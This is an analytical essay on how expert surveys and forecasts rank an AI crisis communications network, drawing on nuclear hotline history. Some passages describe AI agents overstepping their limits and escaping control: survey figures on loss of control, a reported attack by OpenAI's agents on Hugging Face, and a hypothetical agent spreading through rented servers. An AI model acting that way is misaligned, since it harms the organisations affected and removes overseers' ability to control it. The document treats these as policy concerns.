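When researchers report that experts favour a policy, they may mean that the experts support it, expect it to reduce risk, or think governments could realistically adopt it. These measures can rank policies differently. Suppose that a licensing scheme for frontier models would cut the risk of a disaster by 20% but has only a 5% chance of adoption, while a crisis communications network would cut it by 3% and has a 40% chance. Licensing ranks first by effect, but the network ranks first by feasibility and also by expected risk reduction, which is the effect multiplied by the chance of adoption (1.2% for the network and 1% for licensing).

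A policy's rank also depends on the other policies on the list. A network could come first because it is very good, or because the alternatives were expensive, vague or politically hopeless. Even a fair comparison gives only an order, so a government can't use it to judge whether the best policy on the list is worth $5 million a year or $500 million.

Experts have rated a policy that resembles a crisis network in some ways. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, surveyed 76 experts about 27 measures. Three stood out across the types of risk studied: risk assessments and outside audits, both before deployment, and a combined category of safety incident reports and security information sharing. Depending on the risk, between 70% and 91% of the experts agreed that incident reports and information sharing would be effective.

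This is decent evidence that specialists like policies that move information from developers to people who can use it. It is weaker evidence for a crisis network, which, unlike incident reporting, needs someone available to respond at any hour. The percentages also show how many experts agreed that a measure would work, not how much it would reduce risk. A measure would score 90% if nine in ten experts thought it would reduce a risk by only a hundredth.

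Small samples add noise to such ratings. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar ran a Delphi study with 24 US-based experts to identify the most promising legal and policy measures. If one expert changed their mind, support for a policy would shift by about four percentage points, which could be enough to swap two policies near the top of a list.

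### Why a network could appeal to people who disagree

The design of a crisis network suggests some reasons why it might rank well, though the forecasters did not give these reasons themselves.

A crisis communications network costs little and barely restricts what developers can build. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has proposed five criteria for policies that governments can adopt now to prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. Such policies should focus on serious and irreversible harms, do little to slow the spread of existing AI, be worth having even if the feared risks prove unlikely, avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, and avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse. A network easily meets the first three, since it concerns only emergencies, leaves ordinary products alone and would also help with a conventional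 cyberattack. Whether it meets the other two depends on the details. A developer that reports an emergency early could end up worse off than a rival that keeps quiet, and a desk with the power to order shutdowns could misuse that power.

Because the network costs little, people can also support it without agreeing about the danger. In the earlier estimate, a network saved an average of $12 billion of the $100 billion that each severe incident cost. If false alarms and staff cost $120 million a year, the network pays for itself once the yearly chance of a severe incident reaches 1%. A strict limit on AI development that prevents half of the harm but costs the economy $10 billion a year breaks even at a yearly chance of 20%. Someone who puts the yearly chance at 2% and someone who puts it at 30% would disagree about the limit, but both could sensibly vote for the network.

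Disagreements of this kind tend to last. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together people worried about AI and people sceptical of the risk. Participants spent between 25 and 100 hours on it, with a median of 80 hours for the sceptics and 31 for the worried. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but they still disagreed about the risk by 2100. Different expectations for the period up to 2030 did not explain most of the gap, so events in the next few years may not settle it. If more discussion won't produce agreement on the size of the risk, policies that don't need such agreement have an advantage.

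However, a proposal can also have broad appeal because it is vague. One respondent may picture a list of phone numbers and another a treaty-backed system with powers to disconnect servers, yet both may give "crisis communications network" a high score. A policy may also attract little opposition because it threatens no one's interests, including those of developers who would rather avoid stricter rules. A survey could distinguish between these explanations by giving respondents two or three specific designs, including their costs and obligations, and checking whether support remains high.

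### Forecasting adoption

In a related Wave 9 question, the Institute asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that this would happen by 2030. The median expert also gave 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. That six-year range shows the median expert's own uncertainty about the date, not disagreement among experts.

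On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Many people would call that a restriction on safety or security grounds, but the Institute did not count it towards the forecast question. Its resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether a forecast event has occurred, applied only to restrictions on a release, and Anthropic had already released both models. I think the Institute was right to follow its published rules, since changing them afterwards would make the forecasts impossible to score, but this means the forecast covered only part of what governments might do.

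A question about crisis networks would have the same difficulty, only worse, because a network has several parts. The easiest version to satisfy would ask whether one government and one frontier developer have exchanged emergency contacts, and existing channels might already meet it. A stricter version would ask for contacts that answer at any hour, written triggers, members in at least two countries and a joint drill. Say that the contacts have an 80% chance of being in place by 2030, that triggers then follow with a chance of 60%, members in a second country with a chance of 40%, and a drill with a chance of 50%. The chance of the complete network is then

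0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.096,

or just under 10%. A forecaster could truthfully report the chance of "adoption" as 80% or 10%, depending on which question they had been given.

The panelists' reasons for their forecasts on restricting releases may also apply to a crisis network. Those who expected early action took Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model as evidence that AI had reached dangerous capabilities, and they pointed to new European enforcement powers that would take effect in August 2026. Those who expected later action thought that companies' voluntary restraint would substitute for state intervention. A network could be delayed in a similar way, because officials may feel less urgency about building one if developers already warn each other through the Frontier Model Forum, even though the Forum gives officials no one to call. But some panelists who wrote about global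 catastrophes expected smaller "warning events" to lead to protective rules first. If they are right, governments are most likely to adopt a network shortly after an event in which they needed one.

The Metaculus forecasting platform and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI's dangers, have also held a workshop on AI policy. Aldred, in *AI risk and policy forecasts from Metaculus and FLI*, describes how the organisers started with four possible states of the world in 2030 and brought in subject experts and professional forecasters to find the policies that would most reduce existential risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. There were few forecasters, and Metaculus gives low adoption forecasts of 15%, 15% and 7%. These forecasts don't apply to a crisis network, which would demand less of companies than policies such as the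 controls on computing hardware that the workshop also considered. But they show that forecasters can consider a policy valuable and still doubt that anyone will adopt it.

The workshop also shows how to study a policy whose final effect is hard to forecast, by asking about an intermediate outcome. For hardware policies, the forecasters estimated the probability that more than ten organisations would be at the forefront of AI development in 2030. Their estimate was 51% or 68%, depending on the policy. Aldred acknowledges that such policies would affect more than the number of leading developers. For a crisis network, forecasters could usefully estimate how many hours would pass between a developer's discovery of a serious incident and its first contact with a government. Researchers could check that in drills within a year or two, instead of waiting decades for catastrophes.

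### Conditional forecasts and causes

Astral Codex Ten warns that conditional forecasts may not show what difference a network would make, which is what a government deciding whether to build one wants to know. A small calculation shows that these forecasts can be badly misleading.

Assume that there is a 30% chance of a frightening AI incident in the next two years. Governments set up a network in half of the worlds where it happens and in a tenth of the worlds where it does not. The incident is also a sign that AI is more dangerous than people thought, so the chance of a later disaster without a network is 40% after such an incident and 10% otherwise. The network reduces the chance of a disaster by a quarter wherever it exists. A perfectly informed forecaster would then calculate:

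chance of disaster with a network = (0.15 × 0.30 + 0.07 × 0.075) / 0.22 ≈ 23%

chance of disaster without a network = (0.15 × 0.40 + 0.63 × 0.10) / 0.78 ≈ 16%

The network appears to make disasters more likely, although it makes them less likely in every world, because most of the worlds with a network had a frightening incident. If governments decided by lottery whether to build one, the chance of disaster would be about 14% with a network and 19% without it, and that difference is the network's true effect in this example.

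The bias can also run the other way. If careful governments are more likely both to build networks and to regulate AI well, worlds with networks will be safer partly because of the regulation, and the networks will look more effective than they are. Researchers can reduce both biases by asking forecasters to imagine that a lottery decided on adoption, or by holding constant everything else that is true on the day of the decision. With either method, forecasters may still find it hard to ignore what they would normally infer about the world from adoption.

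AI forecasters would be a convenient way to answer hundreds of such questions about different network designs, but they have been less reliable on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. On ordinary questions, they now match or beat the best humans, according to Astral Codex Ten. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested them on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse and seemed not to fully understand what a condition was. The experts Astral Codex Ten consulted expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters.

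### A study that did estimate effects

The Institute's work on AI and biological risk comes closer to what a government would need. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* reports a study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert's starting estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI systems reached certain levels of performance, such as matching expert teams on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories. Under the same assumption, it fell to 0.4% if orders for synthetic genetic material had to be screened and the AI models themselves had protections.

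These numbers are more useful than a ranking because they give the size of the problem and of the improvement in the same unit, so an official can compare the improvement with the cost of screening. The safeguards were also fairly concrete, so respondents were less likely to imagine different policies. A similar study of crisis networks could specify a kind of incident, such as an AI agent spreading through rented servers, and ask respondents to estimate the expected harm with and without a specified network.

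But the numbers are still expert opinion, and testing them against events will take a long time. If the yearly chance of such an epidemic is 1.5%, there is an 86% chance of seeing none in ten years, and if it is 0.4%, there is a 96% chance. Ten years without an epidemic would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the safeguards had worked as well as the experts expected. Forecasts of rare AI disasters would be hard to test for the same reason, which is another reason to forecast intermediate results such as warning times.

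### The panel's record and the dispute over wording

So far, the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters have tended to expect AI to progress more slowly than it has. In the biological-risk study, experts and superforecasters predicted that the dangerous capabilities would not arrive before 2030, but further research with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, indicated that some already existed. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, on LEAP's fourth wave, likewise concludes from recent benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

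This record affects a policy ranking in two ways. If severe incidents arrive sooner than the panel expects, a network is more valuable than its rank suggests. If AI systems also act faster than the panel expects, people on telephones may be too slow to help, and forecasters may be overrating the network. I would trust superforecasters more on adoption than on the abilities of future models, because whether several governments will sign an agreement by a certain date is close to the geopolitical questions on which they earned their reputation.

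The best-known criticism of LEAP concerns how the Institute worded and reported an early question. The Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what share of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. It then reported the answers as though they were the probabilities of the three scenarios. The blogger titotal explained the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

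For example, a panelist may be almost certain that progress will be moderate but expect a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid whatever happens. She would then answer 25% for "rapid", even though she thinks the probability that the rapid description will be the best match is close to zero. Using her 25% to weight the Wave 9 catastrophe forecasts for 2050, with the slow-future figure for everything else, would give a 2% chance of catastrophe. If the true probability of the rapid scenario were 5%, the same calculation would give 1.2%.

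The Institute accepted the criticism and revised both its report and its announcement of the panel. A commenter on titotal's post partly defended the question. Researchers sometimes ask what other people will say because respondents may be more honest about others than about themselves, and some scoring methods use such answers to reward truthfulness. The commenter added that this doesn't settle whether the Institute worded its question well.

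A survey can sometimes reasonably ask forecasters to predict the panel's future opinion. In Wave 8, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. That is a proper probability because the question has a yes-or-no outcome. The same approach could be useful for a crisis network, whose quality is hard to capture in written criteria. The Institute could ask for the chance that most panelists will judge in 2030 that a working network exists. The answer would depend partly on the panel's standards, but an abandoned list of phone numbers wouldn't count as adoption.

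Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a broader objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI don't come from any validated model or method, and that putting a number on a guess gives it undue authority. They also argue that a government must be able to justify costly policies to people who reasonably disagree, and that it can't do so by citing a forecaster's number. They don't reject forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP, which he considers extremely valuable.

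Their objection applies most strongly, among the forecasts above, to the chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, because no one can check that forecast in time to use it. The objection is much weaker against adoption forecasts, since anyone can see by 2030 whether governments have set up a network. It also matters less for cheap policies. An official who wanted to spend a few million dollars on a night desk would not need to defend a figure for extinction risk. She could point to a specific incident, such as an AI agent spreading between companies' servers over a weekend, and explain whom the developer would call.

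## What surveys of nuclear and national-security specialists found

Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 specialists in nuclear weapons policy and 41 superforecasters about ways to prevent nuclear war for *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* The Forecasting Research Institute ran the study with the Open Nuclear Network, an organisation that works on nuclear risk. Of six general policies, both groups most favoured a crisis communications network connecting the leaders of nuclear-armed states. The proposed network did not include AI developers, so the result is not a ranking of AI policies, though it could easily be mistaken for one.

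### The network that nuclear specialists rated

The proposed network would use encryption and keep working even if an attack damaged ordinary communications. Leaders could call each other directly, in pairs or in groups, under agreed protocols, and a governing body of member states would maintain the system and train its users. All nuclear-armed states would have to be active members by the start of 2030. The researchers gave the example of CATALINK, a system proposed by the Institute for Security and Technology. The main nuclear rivals already have hotlines, so participants were judging how much a sturdier system with more members would add to them.

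Participants first estimated the chance that, by 2045, nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. They then estimated how far each policy would reduce that risk, and how likely governments were to adopt it. These are the median answers:

| Policy | Experts: cut in risk | Experts: chance of adoption | Superforecasters: cut in risk | Superforecasters: chance of adoption |
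|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 25% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Failsafe reviews, in which each nuclear-armed state looks for ways it might use its weapons by mistake | 20% | 15% | 10% | 7% |
| Shared rules on AI in nuclear command systems | 20% | 20% | 7% | 9% |
| End of the US president's sole authority to launch | 10% | 10% | 3% | 4% |
| Ratification of the nuclear test ban | 10% | 6.5% | 5% | 5% |
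| Ban on producing new material for weapons | 9% | 5% | 3% | 5% |

For the adoption forecasts, Williams and colleagues extended each deadline by three years, so governments had until the start of 2033 to set up the network.

Both the experts and the superforecasters expected the network to reduce risk the most. When each policy's effect is multiplied by its chance of adoption, the network no longer leads among the experts, scoring 3.75% (0.25 × 0.15) against 4% (0.2 × 0.2) for the rules on AI. It still leads clearly among the superforecasters, with 1.5% against 0.7% for failsafe reviews. Products of medians are rough estimates, so the experts' top two policies are effectively tied.

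Participants also ranked these six policies, along with three aimed at a particular region, by how much they wanted governments to adopt them. Some 58% of experts and 62% of superforecasters ranked the network in their top three. When the researchers asked which policy a nonprofit should spend $500 million promoting, those shares rose to 70% and 77%. The median expert thought the money would raise the network's chance of adoption from 15% to 25%, and the median superforecaster from 10% to 18%.

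The researchers told participants to count only a policy's effects and to ignore what its adoption would reveal about relations between states. This addresses the main problem with conditional forecasts, if participants could follow the instruction.

### Misunderstanding and deliberate attack

The effect of a nuclear hotline depends mainly on how wars start. As a rough formula,

cut in risk = share of the risk that comes from misunderstanding × share of misunderstandings that the network prevents.

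An expert who thinks that half of the risk comes from misunderstanding, and that the network would prevent half of the misunderstandings, would estimate a 25% reduction in risk. One who thinks that only a tenth of the risk comes from misunderstanding can't estimate a reduction above 10%, however good the network is.

In their written reasons, participants who expected a large effect often mentioned the Cuban missile crisis and the danger of misreading an opponent. One sceptic wrote that most of the risk "comes from countries deliberately choosing to act". Another pointed out that hotlines between most of the rivals already work, and that the trouble is getting authoritarian governments to answer them.

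This may also be why superforecasters expected less from the network. The median expert put the chance of a deliberate nuclear attack before 2030 at 1%, and the chance of an inadvertent one, launched by a state that wrongly believes it is under attack, at 1.3%. The median superforecaster said 0.5% and 0.1%. If a deliberate attack is five times as likely as an inadvertent one, better communication can remove only a small part of the risk. Williams and colleagues did not test this explanation.

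The experts also disagreed about how much the network would reduce the risk. A quarter expected a cut of about half or more, and another quarter expected a tenth or less. None thought it would increase the risk overall, although some participants worried that a state could use it to spread false information during a crisis.

I don't see a sensible way to convert these figures into a replacement for the invented 12% cut in harm in the earlier estimate for an AI network, although the superforecasters' 15% is quite close. When two leaders clear up a misunderstanding, the danger may end with the call, whereas a program spreading through rented servers keeps spreading until someone isolates those servers. On the other hand, nuclear rivals already have hotlines and AI developers have very little, so the first good line for AI could add more than an improved line does for nuclear weapons.

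### Who would have to join, and who answered

The adoption forecasts were low partly because every nuclear-armed state had to take part. Participants doubted that North Korea would join, and Israel might have to acknowledge its nuclear weapons to do so. Ten experts on China and the United States considered a less ambitious measure, a regular high-level nuclear dialogue between those two governments. Their median forecast was a 45% chance of adoption and a 25% cut in risk. The sample was tiny, and a dialogue is easier to set up than a secure network for other reasons too. Still, the contrast suggests that an AI network would have better prospects if it started with one government and a few developers than if it required every important country to agree first.

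None of the experts lived in Russia, China, North Korea or Israel, four of the nine states that would have to join. Thirty-four lived in the United States and 15 in Pakistan. The survey was only in English, and most of the experts worked at universities and think tanks, not in government. The study has little direct evidence of how officials in Moscow or Beijing would see the network, even if these experts understand nuclear strategy very well.

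Recruitment may also have favoured the network. The researchers advertised through professional organisations and emailed 514 specialists directly, and people who believe policy can reduce nuclear risk were probably more willing to answer questions that took the median expert about seven and a half hours. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their list of policies leaned towards restraint. Some specialists think stronger arsenals make war less likely, but the network was compared with few policies that would strengthen them.

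### What American practitioners said about AI

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent survey, in which 111 national-security practitioners answered more than 70 questions about AI itself. The Institute for Security and Technology collected the answers between 30 April and 15 July 2026, with support from the Future of Life Institute. The respondents were closer to the US government: 87% were serving or had served in it, and the median respondent had ten years of government experience.

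This survey is not fully independent of the nuclear one. Williams co-wrote both reports, and the Institute for Security and Technology proposed CATALINK, the network the nuclear researchers used as an example. The respondents were different kinds of specialists, but any agreement between the surveys would be more convincing if unconnected teams had run them.

The practitioners thought the main gaps in defending against AI threats were institutional. Speed of response was the most common answer (59%), followed by legal and regulatory frameworks (48%) and coordination between government and industry (38%). This seems to be a strong argument for a crisis network.

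However, "speed of response" could mean the hours it takes to react to an attack or the years it takes the government to buy new software. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues interpret the answer mostly in the second way, and connect it to the Pentagon's long-standing trouble turning promising prototypes into equipment that soldiers can use, which a night desk wouldn't help with. Coordination between government and industry is closer to the purpose of a crisis network, but it also covers routine work such as contracts and joint research.

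The answers about loss of control are more relevant. Respondents said that institutions have no mechanism for acting on a warning sign. When the Institute asked whether operators could detect that an AI agent had exceeded its limits, intervene and restore safe behaviour, 48% said that it depends entirely on implementation and 26% thought it would be difficult or impossible. A crisis network could be part of the missing mechanism by giving whoever saw the warning sign someone to call, but it would not help operators who fail to see the sign.

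The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. Opinions varied widely, with the middle half of answers ranging from 15% to 75%. The press release for the survey, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), instead says that 33% of respondents expected this to happen, which is a different claim. If every respondent had answered 33%, the median would be the same, but none of them would have thought the event more likely than not.

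On broader policy, respondents mostly defined success as avoiding a catastrophe, whether through governance, testing, human control or international norms. They wanted guardrails but had little confidence that institutions were ready to provide them. They would also support much stronger measures than a telephone line. Of the 42 people who answered the cybersecurity questions, 93% favoured mandatory regulation to reduce AI's cyber risks. A network's light demands on developers may therefore not appeal much to this group.

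### Wanting new measures while doubting diplomacy

In another group, 42 specialists in nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons answered questions about AI and nuclear weapons. Of these, 72% wanted confidence-building measures for AI, which are steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other. The release's example is sharing information about how states integrate AI into nuclear command, control and communications. But the Institute also found that respondents doubted whether norms and other diplomatic measures could reduce risk.

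The same person can reasonably hold both views. A norm against handing nuclear decisions to AI works only if rivals obey it, and outsiders may not be able to check whether they do. States that distrust each other can still find shared information useful. If one government says it uses AI to sort radar data but not to recommend launches, another can compare this with its own intelligence. A specialist might also want a measure she expects to help only a little, because it takes little effort to try.

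People may also want a measure without expecting it to happen. In the nuclear survey, the median expert gave the most popular policy a 15% chance of adoption. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) describes an earlier project with Metaculus in which professional forecasters estimated the chances that possible confidence-building measures would succeed. This is more informative than asking whether people want them.

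Another possible explanation is that the two findings cover different groups. The 72% is about 30 people in the nuclear group, while the doubts about diplomacy come from the Institute's summary of the whole survey. Much of the scepticism may have come from the other 69 respondents, who were outside the nuclear group.

The survey was also too small to give a precise figure. Even if the 42 specialists had been a random sample of their profession, which they weren't, true support could easily be anywhere from 58% to 86%. More importantly, the question was about sharing information on nuclear command systems, not about a crisis network between developers and governments. States can publish such information in peacetime without round-the-clock staff, and no AI company needs to take part.

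### Whether officials would believe a developer

In written answers, several practitioners worried about how much the government depends on companies for its understanding of AI. They complained that senior officials lack technical expertise and that the government has "no independent capacity for evaluation". One warned that this dependence lets companies shape policy in ways that put profit before the public interest.

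The first alert on a crisis network would usually be a company's account of its own product. Officials have good reason to believe a developer that reports an embarrassing failure, since the report is against its interest, but they should be more sceptical when it later says that everything is under control. In the Larkfield case, the government would need to check the company's claim that it has switched off its agent. Without technical staff who can do so, the government will receive company claims faster but be unable to verify them.

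The release quotes individual practitioners' complaints but doesn't report how many people gave similar answers, so the complaints don't show how common this distrust is. They are also about policy in general, and officials might trust a company's engineers in an emergency more than they trust its lobbyists in normal times.

### The incidents that came too late

Recent incidents involving loss of control of frontier models became public after the survey closed, and Tkeshelashvili says in the release that they would surely have influenced the results. Tkeshelashvili also says that they all happened after the survey closed, but OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, of August 2026, covers an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face on 11–13 July, while the survey was still open. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, the day after the survey closed.

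The survey is therefore a useful record of what practitioners thought before they knew about these events. The incidents probably made them more worried about loss of control, but the effect on support for a crisis network is harder to guess. Someone could conclude that companies and governments need a faster line, or that developers should stop running such dangerous tests. *IST Convenes Industry, Government, and Researchers on AI and National Security Survey* (Verman and Karlen, October 2026) describes a meeting where the Institute and experts from industry, government and research examined the findings. Asking the same 111 people the same questions again would be a better way to measure how opinion has changed.

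### Do people who know crisis channels value them more?

The surveys don't show how people who have staffed a hotline or used one in a crisis answered. Williams and colleagues describe their experts by years of experience, employer and education, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe theirs by government service, field and knowledge of AI. Some respondents may well have hotline experience, but neither paper identifies them, so their answers are mixed in with everyone else's.

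The groups were also judging different things. The nuclear specialists estimated the effect of a communications line between national leaders, the practitioners named gaps in defences against AI, and the AI specialists surveyed by Uuk and colleagues rated incident reports and information sharing. In the nuclear survey, 89% of experts thought the network would reduce the risk at least somewhat. That is within the range of support among the AI specialists, but the policies and questions differed, so it doesn't show that the two professions are equally enthusiastic.

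In the nuclear survey, experts with more years in the field tended to expect less from the policies, which may mean that experience makes people more doubtful. But this result is an average over five policies, so it may not hold for the network in particular, and long experience at a university is not the same as experience with a hotline. Older experts may also have started their careers in a different political climate. The superforecasters, most of whom were presumably outsiders to nuclear policy, expected less from the network than the experts did but ranked it slightly higher. Which group valued the network more therefore depends on whether "value" means expected effect or preference over other policies.

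Researchers could make a better comparison by giving the same description of an AI crisis network to three groups: people who have run nuclear or military hotlines, members of computer incident response teams, and AI specialists. They could ask each group how many hours the network would save in a specific incident and how often they would expect a call to go unanswered. The hotline staff would probably give the most useful answers about unanswered calls.

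## The record of hotlines and emergency notification in other fields

No one has surveyed hotline staff, so the best evidence on emergency lines is their history. Five cases resemble parts of an AI crisis network: the line between Moscow and Washington, the lines between the American and Chinese militaries, the systems through which governments report nuclear accidents and those for reporting new diseases, and the loose network of specialists who responded to the WannaCry ransomware outbreak. Few of these arrangements specified a notification time in minutes or hours, so only some of them let us compare the promised time with the actual one.

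### The Moscow–Washington line

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, some messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took many hours to arrive. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) describes how Kennedy's advisers had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what Moscow wanted. The proposal for a direct line was already four years old. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) traces it to the strategist Thomas Schelling and a magazine editor, Jess Gorkin, and notes that negotiations had stalled before the crisis. Afterwards, the two governments went from an American working paper to a signed agreement in only about six months, and the line opened on 30 August 1963.

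The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) obliged each government to keep the link working continuously and to ensure "prompt delivery" of messages to its leader, but set no specific time limit. A radio circuit would take over if the wire circuit failed. Each side wrote in its own language and left translation to the recipient. The two governments chose teleprinters over telephones because a live conversation could lead to emotional outbursts, mistranslations and hasty decisions.

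Neither leader sent a substantive message over the Moscow–Washington hotline for almost four years. On 5 June 1967, Israel went to war with its Arab neighbours, some of them Soviet allies. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* records that President Johnson heard about the war at 4:30 a.m. and that the first message from the Soviet premier, Aleksey Kosygin, reached Washington at 7:59. By the time the war ended on 10 June, Washington and Moscow had exchanged 20 messages, one of which repeated an ordinary telegram.

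Clerks stamped times on these messages, so it is possible to check how prompt the delivery was. The U.S. State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* gives the times for the last morning, when Kosygin was threatening military action:

| Kosygin's message left Moscow | It reached Johnson | Johnson's reply left Washington |
|---|---|---|
| 8:48 | 9:05 | 9:39 |
| 9:44 | 10:05 | 10:58 |
| 11:31 | 11:43 | 11:58 |

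All times are Washington time. The messages took between 12 and 21 minutes to reach the president, including a quick translation, which seems prompt. Johnson's replies then took between 15 and 53 minutes, and in every exchange the White House took longer to decide what to say than the staff took to deliver the message. The quick translations carried some risk. Earlier in the war, Johnson received one message at 8:34, but according to the U.S. State Department, the official translation was not ready until 9:20.

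The line was most useful for conveying facts. On 8 June, Johnson used it to tell Kosygin about the attack on the USS *Liberty*, an American ship in the Mediterranean. As Simon and Simon recount, this was the first Kosygin had heard of it, and he passed the news to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so. Two days earlier, Johnson had complained about Soviet press reports that American forces were taking part in the war, and remarked that Moscow knew where his aircraft carriers were. Soviet officials asked their own ships, which had seen no American planes in the fighting, and the accusation disappeared from the Soviet media. Johnson's denial was effective because Moscow could check it. However, Kosygin did not tell him what the Soviet ships had reported, so American diplomats kept rebutting a charge that the Soviet press had already dropped.

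The line also had serious failures. Neither side used it between 12 May and 4 June, as the crisis worsened and a warning could have done the most good. On 10 June, Kosygin used it to deliver an ultimatum, and Johnson responded by moving the US Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. Miller concludes that the hotline made the crisis worse at this point. Simon and Simon attribute the peaceful outcome mainly to the calm of American decision-makers, who sent Kosygin information about the ceasefire instead of threats of their own.

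The hotline also proved faster than the governments using it. On 6 June, Moscow sent its message about ten hours after the end of the overnight meeting at which the Soviet leadership had apparently agreed it. On 10 June, Moscow told a KGB officer to sound out an American official about how Washington would react if Soviet forces intervened, but the two met for lunch only after the leaders had finished their exchange. If Larkfield's chief executive called a minister directly, the two might likewise make decisions before the engineers had explained what the agent was doing.

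Simon and Simon count 11 known episodes in which either side used the hotline during the Cold War. Some of the messages were meant to intimidate. Henry Kissinger wrote that he helped draft one during the India–Pakistan war of 1971 "to keep up the pressure". Jimmy Carter reportedly used the line for the toughest message of his presidency after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

Washington and Moscow kept improving their hotline, adding satellite circuits in 1978, fax machines in 1986 and email in 2008. But in November 2024, as Russia lowered its threshold for using nuclear weapons, Reuters' *Kremlin says Russia-US hotline to deflate crisis not in use* (2024) reported that the line was not being used. TASS's *Moscow-Washington hotline not in use now* (2024) adds that the two presidents had a newer protected channel with a video option but had not used it recently either. According to the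 Kremlin's website, they had last spoken in February 2022.

In 1987, the two governments agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* distinguishes from the leaders' hotline. The centres are less famous than the hotline but have had steadier use. Their staff work around the clock and exchange the notifications that arms control agreements require. The U.S. State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* says that the American centre opened on 1 April 1988 and has since helped carry out 13 treaties and other security agreements. Staff who exchange routine messages are likely to notice a broken circuit or an outdated contact long before an emergency.

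### American calls to the Chinese military

American officials considered proposing a hotline to China as early as 1971, but the two countries did not agree on one until 1998. By 2016 they also had a line for cyber incidents. When relations were bad, the main difficulty was getting someone to talk.

On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Washington called it a spy balloon, while Beijing said it was a weather balloon that had drifted off course. Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline during the spy balloon* (2023) reports that the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to reach his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, within hours. The Vibes' *China refused call with Pentagon chief on day of balloon downing* (2023) quotes the Pentagon's spokesman as saying that officials requested a secure call immediately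 after the balloon was shot down, and that China declined.

China's defence ministry said it refused a dialogue because Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere", according to RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore. Chen (2023), in *A Crisis in Communication*, a commentary from the same school, argues that Beijing consistently refuses American calls during crises. The San Juan Daily Star likewise says this was not the first refusal, citing a dispute in May 2021. If Chen is right, American officials treat a call as a way to calm a quarrel, whereas Chinese officials expect the quarrel to ease before they talk.

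This is a warning for the new US–China channel on AI incidents, but its design could make refusals less harmful. A secure call needs both ministers, so either can prevent it. On the Moscow line, a leader could decline to answer, but the written message still reached his capital. A technical alert about an AI system should therefore go in writing to a staffed desk and be useful to the recipient even if nobody replies, as the program's signature would be in the Larkfield case.

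Chen wants the two countries to build trust first and to reserve the hotline for true emergencies, while Karson and Koh advise regular exchanges. Moscow and Washington did both by using separate channels. Leaders could keep their hotline for emergencies while the risk reduction centres handled daily messages.

### Nuclear accidents after Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, exploded early on 26 April 1986. Soviet authorities did not announce the accident until the evening of 28 April, after instruments at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. The same year, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. Under the convention, a country must "forthwith" notify any others that an accident may affect. It can do so directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body.

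Chatham House argues that the disaster led to binding nuclear safety agreements that Cold War tensions had blocked. It attributes their success partly to the existing agency, which gave governments somewhere to negotiate, and partly to a cross-border threat to human life that nobody could ignore.

The delay of more than two days happened before the treaty, so it explains why governments wanted one but doesn't show how well the treaty has worked. Severe reactor accidents are rare, so there is little evidence of whether a secretive government would now report one quickly. The requirement to report "forthwith" is also hard to enforce, since officials can always claim they were still establishing the facts.

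Chernobyl is nevertheless the closest of the five cases to a developer's position in an AI emergency. The Soviet state ran the reactor, knew the most about the accident and had the most to lose from admitting it. Outsiders were able to detect the radiation, but they have no comparable way to discover that an unreleased AI model can help someone build a biological weapon. If the developer stays silent, a warning has to come from an employee or an outside tester, so an AI network should accept and protect calls from such people as well as from official contacts.

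### Disease outbreaks and COVID-19

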